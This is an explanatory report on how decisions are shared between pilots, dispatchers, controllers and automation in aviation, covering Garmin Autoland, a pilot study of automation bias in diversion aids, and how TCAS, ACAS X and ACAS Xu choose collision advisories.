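# Trust and ethical decisions in AI systems that manage aircraft and airspace

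## Who makes the decisions in flight and in the airspace today?

Machines already do much of the routine work of an airline flight. An autopilot holds course and height, computers on the ground project the paths of aircraft some minutes ahead, and an onboard collision avoidance unit issues an instruction to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. People still make the decisions with the most at stake, such as whether to take off, where to land a damaged aircraft, or which of two converging aircraft has to turn. Developers now propose using artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of this decision-making, and regulators have to decide what evidence would justify relying on it. Some of these decisions are also moral, because they spread risk between passengers, other aircraft and people on the ground. Aviation law currently sets out fairly exactly who makes these decisions.

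### One flight, four decision-makers

For a scheduled flight from Chicago to Seattle, an aircraft dispatcher, an airline employee on the ground, makes the first decisions by planning the route, fuel load and alternate airports. *Responsibility for operational control* (2014), a rule from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), makes the airline responsible for controlling its operations. It makes the dispatcher and the pilot in command, who has final authority over the flight and responsibility for its safety, jointly responsible for the flight's planning, any delay and its release. Both sign the release, and *Responsibility for dispatch release*, in the US government's online code of federal regulations (eCFR), allows them to sign only if both believe the flight is safe to make.

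After departure, the dispatcher follows the flight and passes on whatever the crew needs to know for safety. Although the pilot and dispatcher must both agree before the flight can start, the dispatcher must cancel or replan it if either of them comes to think it cannot continue safely as planned. On charter and other unscheduled flights, a director of operations shares the responsibility with the pilot, including for a diversion, which is a landing at an airport other than the planned destination. The director may delegate the tasks but remains responsible under the FAA rule.

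A traffic flow manager may hold the aircraft at the gate. Flow managers compare the number of flights due at an airport or in a block of airspace with the number it can handle, and they assign delays or new routes when too many are due. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets common rules for its member states, calls this "demand and capacity balancing" and lists it in its *ATM Operational Concept Document* as one of seven components of air traffic management. A flow manager works on hundreds of flights at once and rarely has contact with any one crew.

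From the taxiway onwards, a series of air traffic controllers handles the flight, each covering one area and passing the aircraft to the next. Their main job is to keep aircraft a safe distance apart. They also issue clearances, which are permissions to fly a given route at a given height.

If an engine fails over Montana, the pilot in command chooses the airport and has final authority under the law. The dispatcher looks up the weather, the runway and what the airline can do for the passengers there. A controller moves other traffic out of the way, and a flow manager may have to slow other arrivals at that airport.

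### The pilot's final authority

ICAO's *Rules of the Air* (2024) defines the pilot in command as the pilot whom the operator has put in command and charged with the safe conduct of the flight. That pilot is responsible for following the rules "whether manipulating the controls or not", and so remains responsible when the autopilot or the other pilot is flying. The document also gives the pilot in command "final authority as to the disposition of the aircraft while in command". The pilot may depart from the rules of the air where this is "absolutely necessary in the interests of safety", an exception that matters a great deal for any attempt to automate the job. Over the high seas, ICAO's rules apply without exception. Elsewhere, if they conflict with the rules of the country below, that country's rules apply.

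In the United States, section 91.3 of the federal aviation regulations, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* in the eCFR, makes the pilot directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and the final authority on it. The pilot may break any rule in that part of the regulations in an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, but only to the extent the emergency requires. The FAA can afterwards ask for a written report. ICAO's rule doesn't mention an emergency and requires only that breaking the rule be necessary for safety. Neither text lists the rules a pilot may break or the situations that count, so the pilot has to judge and be able to explain the decision later.

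Scheduled airlines have more specific rules for pilots and dispatchers, which the FAA (2010) explained in a legal interpretation about who may declare an emergency. A dispatcher who learns of an emergency during a flight must notify the pilot in command, find out what the pilot has decided and record the decision. The dispatcher may not declare an emergency against the pilot's view, and may declare one and take whatever action seems necessary only when he or she cannot reach the pilot or loses contact. The FAA based this on the principle that the pilot keeps ultimate authority during flight.

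Pilots can face pressure despite their legal authority. An FAA advisory circular on the work of dispatchers and pilots cites a recommendation that the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, made after investigating Alaska Airlines flight 261, which crashed into the Pacific in January 2000 after a failure in its tail controls. The Board recommended that the FAA instruct airlines not to suggest continued flight for the sake of the schedule. A machine that ranks airports for a crew would be another source of suggestions, and whoever sets its priorities would have influence much like the airline's.

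### Separation and the three layers of conflict management

Separation is the minimum distance, horizontal or vertical, that controllers must keep between aircraft. The usual figures are 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres) horizontally for aircraft en route under radar, and 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) vertically. Aircraft need only one of the two, so a jet may pass directly over another if it is at least 1,000 feet higher, and two jets may fly at the same height if they stay at least 5 nautical miles apart.

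Separation distances vary with the place and the equipment. FLYING's *Separation Standards*, which explains the FAA's order to controllers for pilots, gives a range of 3 to 5 miles depending on the type of control facility and the quality of the radar data. Near airports, 3 miles is common. Under the order's 2014 edition, *Radar Separation*, the gap between two departing aircraft can grow from 3 miles to 5 as they enter en route airspace, provided that it keeps growing and that their courses diverge or the one in front is faster. In one radar mode, the figure doubles to 10 miles at or above 60,000 feet. A large aircraft's wake can also increase the distance. Under the FAA's *Radar Separation* rules, a heavy jet stays 6 miles behind a "super" class aircraft, such as the Airbus A380, when the larger aircraft is low and slow. For vertical separation, IVAO's *IFR Separation without radar*, a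 training page from a flight-simulation network, gives 1,000 feet up to 29,000 feet and 2,000 feet above that. Where aircraft and airspace meet a stricter height-keeping standard, 1,000 feet is enough up to 41,000 feet.

Regulators have changed these numbers when the evidence supported it. In 2015 the FAA extended the 3-mile minimum to some airspace up to 23,000 feet. AINonline's *FAA Expands Use of 3-nm Separation at Mid-Altitudes* (2015) reports that the FAA based the change on safety studies that combined analysis, simulation and flight tests.

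Controllers have to work ahead of the traffic because aircraft can close on each other very quickly. Two airliners flying towards each other at 480 knots each close at 960 knots, or 16 nautical miles a minute, so they cover 5 miles in about 19 seconds. A controller who waited until separation fell below the minimum would have almost no time left to act. Controllers therefore look for conflicts, meaning predicted losses of separation, and try to resolve each one several minutes before the loss would happen.

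ICAO divides the whole task into three layers. It set them out in the operational concept it put before its air navigation conference in 2003, and IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, lists them in its comments on that concept:

- *Strategic conflict management* is planning ahead. It includes the design of routes and the flow manager's delays, and it keeps many conflicts from arising at all.
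- *Separation provision* is the tactical work of keeping aircraft at least the minimum distance apart. In controlled airspace this mostly means a controller with a radar screen and a radio.
- *Collision avoidance* is for the moments when separation has failed. A system on board detects the other aircraft and issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or level off, which the crew then flies.

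IFATCA warned that designers must respect the different nature of the layers that protect aircraft from collision. The ICAO Secretariat devoted a separate paper to collision avoidance and to what "independent" should mean for it. If one faulty radar feed or one software error could disable both the controller's tools and the last defence on board, the aircraft would effectively have one layer of protection instead of two. A learned system that worked in more than one layer would raise the same problem.

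In the last layer, collision avoidance, responsibility returns to the pilot in command. Nothing in the ICAO rules relieves the pilot of the duty to take whatever action will best avert a collision, including a manoeuvre based on a resolution advisory.

In its 2003 concept, which had a planning horizon of 2025 and beyond, ICAO expected machines to take on more of this work through "automated decision-support or decision-making tools" for air traffic services. But the concept's guiding principles made people responsible for "managing the system, monitoring its performance, and intervening, when necessary".

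### Fixed-rule automation and learned systems

Nearly all the automation in service follows rules that engineers wrote. If the aircraft drifts left of the selected heading, the autopilot uses a formula to calculate how far to bank right, and a reviewer can trace that formula to a written requirement. The autopilot may be very complicated, and crews sometimes misunderstand it, but engineers specified each of its responses.

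A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data or in simulation, rather than from rules that someone writes out. Developers might show a neural network (a program with many adjustable numbers) thousands of pictures of runways and adjust the numbers until it finds the runway in new pictures. They can measure how often it succeeds, but they usually can't point to the line of code that makes it succeed. Conventional safety assurance methods assume that a designer can explain every aspect of the design, as the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* acknowledges, and such explanations do not carry over readily to AI. The roadmap also separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed once in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in operation and would need its own assurance methods.

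Today's standard collision avoidance system, the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), uses fixed rules. Its designers worked through encounter scenarios and wrote the logic for them. Its successor, ACAS X, is closer to the border between fixed-rule automation and AI. The FAA describes its logic as weighted risk models produced by machine learning, although the logic does not change after installation.

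Under the heading "Avoid Personification", the FAA also uses the roadmap to ask people to treat AI as an algorithm or a computer. In its view, AI can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a copilot, and it is not accountable for anything; when automation takes over a task, responsibility for that task moves from the human operator to the designer. The FAA is concerned that a pilot who thinks of the system as a colleague may wrongly expect it to fail the way a colleague does.

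### The European levels of AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI by its relation to the person using it. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI in June 2026, a consultation document without binding force, and used these terms:

| Level | EASA's wording | Where the person is |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 AI | "human augmentation/assistance" | Present, and deciding |
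| Level 2 AI | "human-AI cooperation and collaboration" | Present, and overseeing |
| Level 3 AI | "advanced automation" | Remotely present, or not present during the operation |

The right-hand column for Levels 1 and 2 draws on a paper EASA (2026) wrote for a conference of aviation authorities in Kuala Lumpur in September 2026. In it, EASA describes Level 1 AI as helping a person gather information, analyse it or make decisions. A Level 2 system makes decisions or takes actions automatically under human oversight, and a Level 3 system may run operations with little or no human intervention in real time. EASA also has a Level 0, for AI that processes information in the background with no link to a decision.

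In the case of the failed engine over Montana, a Level 1 learned system would rank the nearby airports and leave the choice to the crew. A Level 2 system would select an airport and begin the turn while the crew watched and could override it (cancel or replace what it was doing). A Level 3 system would fly a cargo aircraft to the airport with one person or nobody watching from the ground. The law on final authority assumes a pilot in command who can judge that a rule must be set aside, so it fits Level 1 well but Level 3 badly.

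Most products offered to airlines are at the lower levels. In September 2026, AVweb reported on ten AI systems that EASA had picked from 50 competition entries. One, from Kairós Aeroespacial, helps a crew organise information and compare options when making a decision. "The pilot remains the decision-maker," the company said, which would make the system Level 1.

EASA describes Level 2 as collaboration, which fits poorly with the FAA's advice against describing AI in human terms. Their positions are closer than their wording suggests, because EASA also wants humans to have a clear role, with training, alerts and a workable override. These definitions don't cover what a company must do to gain approval at each level.

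### Trust, trustworthiness and assurance

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system when something is at stake. A system is trustworthy if its properties justify relying on it, whether or not anyone does. Accidents have happened both when people trusted untrustworthy systems and when they didn't trust trustworthy ones.

In February 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 was approaching Amsterdam with its autothrottle, which sets engine power, switched on. A faulty altimeter gave a height close to the ground, and the autothrottle cut the engines to idle as if for touchdown. The crew trusted it to hold the speed and noticed too late that it wasn't doing so. The aircraft stalled, and nine people died.

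Pilots can also distrust a system that is working correctly. In May 2012, a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight in Indonesia flew towards Mount Salak in cloud. Its terrain warning system correctly sounded repeated warnings, but the pilot in command thought a database error had caused them and switched the system off. All 45 people on board died.

EASA lists over-trust and under-trust among the difficulties of AI in aviation. The aim is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the system's reliability in the situation at hand. The autothrottle at Amsterdam had worked on many earlier flights, so a crew's experience alone is a poor guide to rare failures.

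Regulators ask for assurance, the planned work that gives justified confidence that a system meets its safety requirements. For the FAA, safety assurance includes all the activities and records that sufficiently justify judging the risks acceptable. For AI, EASA wants evidence that the system performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. This includes evidence about the selection, labelling and quality of the training data, because a trained model's behaviour depends on that data. A survey in which pilots report that they like a system would not count as assurance, because it measures their trust rather than the system's trustworthiness.

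## How does a machine choose where to land?

Crews divert because of a failed engine, a sick passenger, a storm over the destination or a closed runway. The choice of airport goes through much the same steps each time, whether a pilot or a computer makes it:

1. *Detect the problem.* Someone or something has to notice that the flight can't continue as planned. A computer needs a measurable sign, such as falling cabin pressure or a long spell in which the pilot touches nothing.
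2. *Find the airports within reach.* Fuel usually sets the range. If every engine has failed, height sets it, because the aircraft can only glide.
3. *Discard airports that break a hard limit.* The runway may be too short, the flight there may use up the fuel reserve, mountains may block the way, or the cloud may be too low for a landing.
4. *Rank the rest.* All the remaining airports are usable, but one may be closer and another may have better weather.
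5. *Fly there*, and check the choice again as weather and fuel change.
6. *Tell others.* Controllers have to move other traffic, and the airport may need to send for an ambulance or a fire crew.

A computer is well suited to ruling out airports, because a runway either meets the required length or doesn't. Ranking the remaining airports is harder, because someone must decide how many minutes of flying a better hospital is worth, which no instrument can measure.

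Many airlines teach pilots to work through a similar list, FOR-DEC, which stands for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check. The hyphen marks a pause for reflection before the decision, as Zhang, Feger and colleagues explain in *Beyond Recommendations* (2024). But one pilot told the researchers that working through every step could take hours, when the aircraft might have only thirty minutes of fuel left.

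### Garmin Autoland

Autoland, a system already on the market, carries out the whole sequence without a pilot. Garmin, a US maker of cockpit electronics, designed it for small aircraft whose only pilot collapses. It received its first certification in May 2020, on the Piper M600, a single-engine turboprop. By October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft had it, according to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*. Garmin's engineers wrote Autoland's rules instead of having it learn them from data, so the same inputs always lead to the same airport.

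The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a safety notice for pilots and controllers, describes a system that a passenger can start with a button. The system also starts by itself after a loss of cabin pressure, a period of unstable flight, or a certain time without any action from the pilot. Anyone on board then has up to 10 seconds to cancel a manual activation, or two minutes to cancel an automatic one. A pilot can also cancel at any later point with the red autopilot disconnect button.

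Autoland then sets the aircraft's transponder (the device that identifies it on radar) to the emergency code and broadcasts a mayday call. Unless terrain is close, it holds the aircraft straight and level for 25 seconds. This gives controllers time to move other traffic, according to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*.

The software searches for airports within 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres), or within the range of the remaining fuel if that is less. It considers only airports with a published satellite-guided approach. It then weighs fuel, runway length, wind, weather, terrain, surrounding airspace and whether the airport has a control tower. Garmin's engineers told the magazine Twin & Turbine that the manufacturer of each aircraft sets the weights, because aircraft differ in the weather and runways they can handle. The manufacturer therefore decides, long before any emergency,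 how much runway length to give up for better weather. For the M600, Piper asked for at least 5,000 feet of runway (about 1,500 metres) but accepts 4,500 feet if there is no other choice.

Some of the rules imitate a pilot's common sense. The software normally routes the aircraft around heavy rain, but if the aircraft is already in it when the system starts, the software relaxes that limit and continues. When the landing is more than 20 minutes away, it predicts where a storm will be by then, and it can pick another airport or circle until the storm has passed. It repeats the evaluation until the aircraft reaches the final approach fix, where the last descent to the runway begins, and after that it is committed to landing.

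The calculation takes 0.8 seconds or less according to Twin & Turbine, and 0.3 seconds according to Plane & Pilot's *Teaching Garmin Autoland To Think Like A Pilot*. Garmin's engineers accepted the weights as correct when the company's test pilots reviewed the results and said they would have made the same choice. That is a reasonable check for a system meant to replace a pilot, but it would not reveal a mistake that the pilots tend to make too.

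Autoland also lacks information that a pilot would have or could ask for:

- It has no data on other aircraft and does not follow a resolution advisory.
- It does not change its route when a controller asks.
- It cannot go around, which means abandoning a landing and climbing away, even if another aircraft is blocking the runway.
- Older versions of its software can select an airport with a closed runway. Newer versions read digital notices of closures.

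It also tends to avoid airports that handle more than 15 million passengers a year. This keeps the busiest airports from having to close suddenly, but they often have the longest runways and are close to a large city's hospitals.

Garmin could accept these gaps because a passenger who can't fly has little chance of landing the aircraft without the system, so even an imperfect one is a large improvement. Phil Straub, who heads Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current, an aviation news site, that losing the only pilot is a "post-catastrophic" event.

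### The first real emergency

On 20 December 2025 a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. As it climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin suddenly lost pressure, and both pilots put on oxygen masks. The automatic systems took over, selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed the aircraft there. This account comes from a statement by the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025). King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* quotes Garmin's confirmation that this was the first use of Autoland "from start-to-finish in an actual ...".

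The pilots were conscious throughout and could have cancelled the landing. The operator's chief executive, Chris Townsley, said they chose to leave the system on because they were in cloud over mountains with ice forming on the aircraft, and didn't know why the pressure had failed. He said they monitored the system and were ready to take back control if it malfunctioned.

Another reason he gave was the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of the emergency systems. The pilots could not use the radio normally while keeping the automatic landing. According to The Air Current, another pilot in the area recorded one of the crew saying that they could speak only on the emergency frequency. To change frequency, they would have had to cancel Autoland.

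The radio messages were the weakest part of the system's performance that day. Its automated voice repeatedly and falsely announced "pilot incapacitation". The tower controller told another pilot that the aircraft had no working radio, cleared the King Air to land on any runway, and closed the airport to other traffic. Controllers and rescue crews were preparing for an emergency different from the real one, although treating the aircraft as pilotless was cautious and nobody was hurt.

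Garmin and the FAA had certified Autoland for use when the pilots cannot fly, and the King Air's flight manual supplement limits it to emergencies that result from pilot incapacitation. Garmin could therefore meet a lower reliability standard than the one for automatic landing systems on airliners, which need two or three copies of their main components. The lower standard is harder to justify when two healthy pilots are on board, because Autoland then has to do better than they would. Straub said that Garmin was learning from the event, and the FAA said it was investigating. In June 2026 Garmin still maintained that the system had performed as expected, according to AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026).

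Daleo (2026) reports in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* that, as of October 2026, the landing near Denver was the only recorded use of Autoland in a real emergency. One success is very weak evidence of reliability, since a system that fails 95% of the time would still have a 5% chance of passing a single trial. Most of the evidence for Autoland comes from Garmin's own testing, which had reached 800 flights in the M600 by spring 2019.

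### Three airports and one sick passenger

An invented example shows how much the ranking depends on its weights. An airline passenger has chest pains, and three airports meet all the hard limits. The coastal airport is closest but has fog and only a small clinic. The valley airport is further away and has a general hospital. The city airport is furthest and has a specialist heart centre.

The computer gives each airport an expected cost, which is the cost of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together. The airport with the lowest total wins. Suppose that the designers chose these costs:

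- Each minute until landing costs 1 point.
- Arriving to find that the weather prevents a landing costs 60 points, because the crew must then fly on to another airport.
- Each grade by which the hospital falls short of a heart centre costs 10 points.

The valley airport's total is 43 points: 30 for time, 3 for weather (5% of 60) and 10 for the hospital.

| Airport | Minutes to landing | Chance that weather prevents landing | Hospital grades below the best | Expected cost at 10 points a grade | Expected cost at 12 points a grade |
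|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal | 20 | 20% | 2 | 52.0 | 56.0 |
| Valley | 30 | 5% | 1 | **43.0** | 45.0 |
| City | 43 | 2% | 0 | 44.2 | **44.2** |

With the same passenger, weather and aircraft, the computer selects the valley airport at 10 points a grade but the city airport at 12, which keeps the passenger in the air for 13 more minutes. The choice switches at 11.2 points, so raising this one weight by an eighth is enough.

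Small errors in the inputs can have the same effect. With the original weights, the city airport also wins if the chance of bad weather in the valley is above 7% instead of 5%, and few forecasts are precise enough to distinguish the two. The coastal airport loses in all these cases, so the computer can reject it with some confidence. The inputs don't justify a firm choice between the other two, and showing the crew that they are nearly equal would be more useful than showing a single winner.

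The costs are a matter of judgement. A heart specialist might give the hospital much more weight, while an airline might add a cost for stranding the other passengers. The formula treats the weather risk as a cost like any other, although everyone on board bears that risk for the sake of one person. It also leaves out harm to people on the ground.

### Aids for airline crews

Airliners have two pilots, so developers have mostly looked for ways to help a crew choose. Airbus has also tested something closer to Autoland. In January 2023 it announced that its subsidiary Airbus UpNext was testing a set of technologies called DragonFly on an A350-1000, a large long-haul jet. In a simulated case of an incapacitated crew member, DragonFly calculated a new route that accounted for terrain, weather and restricted airspace, and communicated with air traffic control and the airline's operations centre.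 Airbus combined this with automatic landing and help for pilots while taxiing.

The link to the operations centre matters because the airline's staff may know about problems, such as a shortage of parking stands, that no weather feed or runway database would show. DragonFly was a demonstrator, not a product airlines could buy, and Airbus described the project as a way to explore whether such systems were feasible and useful.

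FOR-DEC AI, Kairós Aeroespacial's entry in the competition at EASA's September 2026 conference in Cologne, is much less ambitious. It is named after the pilots' checklist. According to AVweb, it sets out the options and helps crews identify what is uncertain, and the company intends crews to be able to trace its reasoning. According to a company leaflet, the software works with electronic flight bags, the tablets on which pilots keep charts and documents, and the company validated it in its own A350 simulator.

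These claims come from the developer, in a leaflet that also invites investors to join. The conference medals add little evidence because attendees voted on them. A safety assessment would have to examine how the aid affects pilots' decisions when it is wrong, which researchers have tested with a different system.

### An experiment with 32 pilots

Zhang and colleagues asked whether a diversion aid should recommend an airport at all. They recruited 32 professional pilots from four German airlines and put each one alone in a desktop simulator of an Airbus A320, with a tablet that listed the surrounding airports. Each pilot used one of four versions of the aid, so there were eight pilots in each group:

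- The *baseline* version showed the facts about each airport in a table, without any AI.
- The *recommendation* version ranked the airports and marked up to three as the best.
- The *continuous support* version never recommended an airport. It ran during normal flight too, and highlighted possible problems in yellow or red, such as a wet runway.
- The *combined* version gave continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

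The ranking used a weighted sum, like the three-airport example, except that it penalised an airport more for missing a target than it rewarded one for exceeding it. The researchers tuned the weights by hand and used no machine learning. They noted that, with so many criteria, it was still hard to see why a particular airport ranked first.

All the pilots flew three scenarios. In the first, an engine failed on a flight from Geneva to London, and the aid performed well. It recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, and 30 of the 32 pilots went there, including most of those who saw no recommendation.

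In the second scenario, a passenger had a suspected heart attack between Tenerife and mainland Europe. The system recommended Casablanca, the nearest option. The researchers expected resistance because pilots in an earlier focus group had said they would prefer Faro in Portugal or a return to Tenerife, but 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca. Fourteen of them said they would normally have preferred Faro, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer. Almost everyone in the baseline group chose it too, so the recommendation doesn't explain the result.

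The third scenario tested whether pilots relied too much on the system. A power cut closed Hamburg, the destination, about an hour before landing. The system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but it had no traffic data, and Hanover was filling up with other flights diverted from Hamburg. The researchers counted a pilot as over-reliant if he or she chose Hanover without considering the traffic.

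| Version of the aid | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendation | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Combined | 3 of 8 |

This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The researchers had even warned the pilots beforehand that the AI did not consider anything missing from the table, and encouraged them to think beyond it. Most of those in the baseline group who avoided Hanover did so because they thought of the traffic, so the problem was not obscure to professionals.

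Only the recommendation group differed from the baseline by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.02). Its estimated risk was six times the baseline's, but with eight pilots per group that estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 39). The results for the other two versions could easily be due to chance.

Even without recommendations, continuous support can also bias a crew through what its designers choose to highlight. The system marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red, and several pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they considered the runway safe.

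After the engine failure, recommendations alone saved pilots less time than continuous support did. Compared with the baseline group, pilots decided about 85 seconds faster with recommendations, 99 seconds faster with continuous support, and 119 seconds faster with both. In the medical emergency, pilots with both decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, although this result was only weakly significant (p = 0.07). According to the researchers, pilots who had followed the hints during normal flight already had a plan, which the recommendation quickly confirmed, while pilots without that preparation had to work backwards from the recommendation to check it. When Hamburg closed, there was little time pressure, and all four groups took about equally long.

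Thirty of the 32 pilots said afterwards that the quick overview of information helped most, and even the baseline version provided that. Seventeen wanted to know exactly what the figures included, such as whether the fuel on arrival included the final reserve, while far fewer asked how the AI worked.

The study has clear limits. Airliners have two pilots who check each other, and a second pilot might have thought of the traffic at Hanover. The German Aerospace Centre has since tested another cockpit assistant, from the EU-funded JARVIS project, with 21 commercial pilots in September and October 2025. According to *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, on the EU's research information site CORDIS, that test examined the pilots' situational awareness, workload and decisions in three phases of flight. It did not repeat Zhang's comparison, which still needs testing with full crews and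 larger groups.

### Flight 1549 and the time needed to understand

In Zhang's scenarios, the pilots learned what had gone wrong from a message on the screen, and timing began only when they turned to the aid. Real crews first have to work out what has happened. The best-known example is US Airways flight 1549, an Airbus A320 that took off from LaGuardia Airport in New York on 15 January 2009. At about 2,800 feet it flew into a flock of geese and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed it on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people on board survived.

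The National Transportation Safety Board later used simulator runs to examine whether the aircraft could have reached a runway. Pilots tried to glide back to LaGuardia or to Teterboro, a smaller airport in New Jersey. When they turned towards an airport as soon as the engines failed, they landed successfully in 8 of 15 runs. Given those results, a program that ranked only the reachable runways might have recommended going back.

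But the simulator pilots knew in advance that the engines would fail and where they would turn. The real crew had to recognise the bird strike, find out whether either engine could still produce thrust, try to restart them and compare the options. When a simulator pilot waited 35 seconds to allow for some of this before turning back to LaGuardia, the attempt failed. The Board concluded in its accident report (2010) that landing on the river had given the people on board the best chance of survival.

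A fair test of a diversion system would measure time from the bird strike, including how long the system takes to detect the failure and how long the crew takes to understand and accept its advice. Ranking airports faster would save little of that time. Autoland ranks airports in under a second, but after an automatic activation it waits two minutes for a pilot to cancel before it takes control. On flight 1549, those two minutes would have been more than half the time between the bird strike and landing in the river.

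## How does a machine keep aircraft apart?

A crew has well under a minute to avoid a mid-air collision. A controller usually has several minutes to resolve a conflict, and a traffic flow manager may have hours to prevent one. Machines have the largest role where people have the least time to act. Collision avoidance units issue instructions to crews to climb or descend, while controllers still decide themselves how to separate aircraft. US flow managers have received recommendations from an AI tool since September 2026.

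### How TCAS II works

TCAS II, the version of the Traffic Collision Avoidance System that airliners carry, works without ground equipment. About once a second, it sends a radio query to the transponders of nearby aircraft. It calculates the distance to each aircraft from the delay before the reply, and the reply contains that aircraft's altitude. After a few replies, it can calculate how quickly the two aircraft are approaching each other.

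The collision avoidance unit divides the distance to another aircraft by the closing speed to get the time left until the two are closest. It first issues a traffic advisory, which only tells the crew where to look. If the aircraft are also converging in height, a resolution advisory follows when about 35 seconds remain at high altitude, or as few as 15 near the ground. Two airliners meeting head-on at a closing speed of 960 knots are still more than 9 nautical miles apart at 35 seconds.

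To choose the advisory, the unit projects a climb and a descent for its own aircraft and compares the height difference each would produce. It picks the direction that gives the larger difference, then the mildest instruction that gives enough room, which may be just to level off. It never issues an instruction to turn, because its antenna can't measure the other aircraft's direction accurately enough.

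If both aircraft have TCAS II, the first unit to choose whether to climb or descend sends a message that stops the other from choosing the same direction. If both choose the same direction simultaneously, the unit on the aircraft with the higher transponder address changes its choice. Each unit keeps checking and can strengthen or reverse its advisory. The scheme depends on both crews complying, and in the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, one crew followed a controller's instruction instead.

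### ACAS X and the cost of a false alarm

Changing one of the fixed rules in TCAS II to improve a particular kind of encounter can make another kind worse. For ACAS X, engineers describe the problem and have a computer work out the rules. The description takes the form of a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of choices made one after another under uncertainty. It has four parts:

- *States* describe the encounter at one moment, such as the distance between the aircraft and their speeds.
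- *Actions* are the possible advisories, including no advisory.
- *Transition probabilities* say how likely each state is to follow from the present one. The other aircraft may level off or keep climbing, and the pilot may respond late.
- *Costs* say how bad each event is. A collision costs by far the most, while an alert costs a little and a reversal, such as telling a climbing crew to descend, costs more than an ordinary alert.

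"Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the encounter reached that state. The state therefore has to include the previous advisory, or the computer couldn't detect that a new advisory would reverse it.

A method called dynamic programming then works backwards from the moment when the aircraft are closest. At that moment the cost is known, because they have either collided or missed. One second earlier, the computer can find the best action by looking at where each one is likely to lead, and so on back through the encounter. In symbols, the lowest expected cost J from a state s is

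J(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′) ]

where c is the immediate cost of action a, and P is the probability that the next state is s′. The computer does all this before the system is installed and stores the results in a table. In flight, the unit only has to look up the present state and take the best-scoring advisory.

An invented example shows how the costs affect the timing of an alert. Another aircraft is climbing towards yours. In four out of five such encounters, it levels off in time. In the rest it keeps climbing, and 5% of those end in a collision if nobody acts. An immediate alert prevents 90% of the collisions. Waiting five seconds shows whether the other aircraft has levelled off, but an alert then prevents only 85%. These risks are much higher than in real traffic.

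If an alert costs 1 point, the best policy depends on the cost of a collision:

| Policy | Alerts per 10,000 encounters | Collisions per 10,000 encounters | Expected cost if a collision costs 10 | Expected cost if a collision costs 1,000 | Expected cost if a collision costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never alert | 0 | 100 | **0.1** | 10.0 | 100.0 |
| Wait, then alert if needed | 2,000 | 15 | 0.2 | **1.7** | 15.2 |
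| Alert at once | 10,000 | 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 | **11.0** |

Alerting at once prevents five more collisions than waiting does, but adds 8,000 alerts in encounters where the other aircraft was going to level off anyway, or 1,600 extra alerts for each collision prevented. The computer therefore alerts at once if it weights a collision more than 1,600 times as heavily as an alert, and otherwise waits.

A higher ratio leads to more advisories, which carry their own risks. Each advisory moves an aircraft away from the height its controller expects, possibly towards a third aircraft, and crews who get many needless advisories may start to doubt the real ones. The computer finds the best policy for the penalties it is given, but people have to choose those penalties, as they do for the weights in Autoland.

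### Why engineers compressed the ACAS Xu table

ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, can also advise turns, which makes its table much larger. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the horizontal part. Seven quantities define the state: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, the two speeds, the time until vertical separation is lost, and the previous advisory. The five possible actions are no advisory, a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees a second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees a second.

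Dynamic programming produced a table of hundreds of gigabytes. The engineers shrank it by a factor of 180 by removing states where the scores changed smoothly, which left 120 million states with five scores each. Those 600 million numbers took up more than 2 gigabytes. Julian and colleagues wanted a system that would run on older equipment, because certifying new computer hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive, even though a modern phone could easily hold that much data. They estimated that anything under 120 megabytes would be small enough.

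The researchers first tried decision trees, which sort states through a series of yes-or-no tests. Trees of up to 100 megabytes gave a different advisory than the table did in more than 6% of states. A neural network needed only 2.4 megabytes, about a thousandth of the table's size.

The usual way to train the network is to reduce the average error in its scores, but the two best advisories often have almost the same score, so a tiny error can swap them. When the researchers trained a network this way, it reproduced the table's turning advisories only 72–74% of the time. They then increased the penalty for scoring the best advisory too low or the others too high, and agreement rose to 90–94%.

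In that study, one large network was also slower than the table, so the researchers divided the work among several smaller ones. The best-known set has 45 networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 neurons, according to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026). Together they contain about 600,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 600 million numbers in the table.

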